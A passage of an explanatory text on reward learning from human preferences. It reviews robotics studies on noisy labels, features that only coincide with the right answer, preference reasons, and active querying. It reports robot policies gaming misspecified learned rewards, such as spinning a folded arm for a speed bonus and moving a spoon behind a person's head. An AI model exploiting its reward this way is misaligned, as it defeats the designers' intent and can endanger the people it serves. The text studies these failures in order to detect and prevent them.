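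Tien and colleagues tested four kinds of simulated imperfect labeller. One followed the Bradley–Terry model, one gave less weight to earlier steps, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. The trained robots did much worse with noisy labels, but the reward models still predicted new comparisons accurately. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another that was trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

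The Bradley–Terry labeller made the kind of mistakes that, in Skalse and colleagues' theory, show how strong preferences are. Its labels still led to far worse behaviour than perfect labels did. The theory assumes unlimited data, whereas Tien and colleagues' largest data set had 52,326 comparisons.

### Features that coincide with the right answer

A learner can also explain correct answers by the wrong feature. Tien and colleagues trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks, with all the relevant information available. The labels came from the true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one:

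| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, good runs in the data had slightly faster joint movements on average. The reward model gave a small bonus for speed, which the robot obtained by folding its arm and spinning. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from the front, so moving it further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward kept increasing as the spoon moved back, even behind the person's head. Both models predicted new comparisons well because those comparisons came from the same kinds of runs as the training data, but training a policy on the reward produced runs unlike any in the data.

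Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It didn't help with the feeding task, where the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the task depends on. Penalizing robots for behaving differently from the training data made performance worse.

More recent work asks people to give reasons for their preferences. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on tasks in which a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. Every comparison came with a reason, such as "the cube is larger". In each task, the larger cube had the same color throughout training, and the researchers swapped the colors for testing.

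A language model turns the reason into a direction in the reward model's representation space. The method splits each run's representation into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it. Training encourages the reward model to explain the preference with the first part and, in the stricter version, to give the two runs equal scores on the second. The table shows how often the stricter version and a model without reasons chose the right run after the color swap.

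| Task and setup | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up, trained on two tasks | 60% | 82% |
| Place, trained on two tasks | 82% | 94% |
| Pick up, trained on two tasks from images | 17% | 71% |
| Pull, trained on four tasks | 91% | 86% |

The 17% is well below chance, which suggests the model was mostly following color. Reasons usually helped, but not in the pulling task. When only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons, accuracy on the first task was still 78%. A program generated all the preferences and reasons, so the study doesn't show how well the method handles vague or mistaken explanations from people.

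*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a program that directs people's attention before they compare trajectories. A person first demonstrates a task, and the program works out which features it learned well from the demonstrations, which it learned poorly and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-learned features, discards its estimates for the poorly learned ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then chooses comparisons that should reveal the most about the poorly learned features, and it can tell the person to focus on those features.

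In simulation, the corrected starting point improved average performance by 13.0% after five questions, compared with standard active learning. The largest gain in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study with 12 people, the corrected starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone. The researchers gave the program the correct list of poorly taught features, so the study doesn't show what happens when that list is wrong.

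Explanations made the questions easier to answer, but they can hide trade-offs. When the simulated demonstrations left only one feature poorly learned, explanations helped at first, but performance later declined. If a person considers only the distance from the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters relative to keeping the cup upright. Some participants said they wanted to balance the features themselves.

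Neither method in its current form would learn the bell task. Both add up features of individual steps, so neither has a suitable feature for a reason such as "it returned to the room that called." Reasons could still help a learner that has memory, for example by showing which event needs a label.

### Checking a learned objective

If the result is a formula or a small automaton, an engineer can read it and look for requirements that make no sense, such as counting b's. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study often approved faulty formulas, so it is safer to read the rule alongside examples of runs it accepts and rejects. Neural rewards are harder to read, but Tien and colleagues could calculate how each input affected the reward at each step. This revealed the bonus for joint speed, although they already knew that speed was irrelevant.

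New test runs should include changes that distinguish the intended rule from its likely substitutes. For the bell task, an engineer can keep the robot's route and change which bell rings. For the cubes, an engineer can keep the sizes and swap the colors. Testing on a random held-out part of the original comparisons doesn't distinguish the rules, as the accuracy figures for the three robot tasks show.

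Runs from the trained policy are especially useful to compare. In all three of those tasks, the learned reward scored the poorly performing robot above the one trained on the true reward. A person who compared one run from each robot would probably have exposed the problem. The engineer can add such comparisons to the data, retrain and test again.

A program can also choose questions for which plausible models predict different answers. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) describes two ways to do this. One picks the pair of runs for which the models' predictions vary most. The other picks the pair whose answer should provide the most information about which model is right. Suppose one model gives a 95% chance that the person prefers the first run, and an equally plausible model gives 5%. The answer then provides about 0.71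 bits of information. If both models give 50%, the answer provides none, even though it is uncertain.

Training many separate neural networks to find where they disagree is slow. Zhou and Biyik instead vary one network's parameters along a small set of directions and track which of the resulting reward models are plausible. In tests on standard control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four other methods did, and it ran much faster.

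These questions can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. If every model lacks memory or the label for knocking, they may all agree and still be wrong. Repeating questions provides a separate check. Suppose a person gives the same answer to a repeated question 90% of the time, which corresponds to about 95% accuracy if mistakes are independent. If the best model still predicts only 75% of new answers after many more comparisons, the person's inconsistency can't explain all the errors, and the engineer should look for a missing event or give the model more memory.
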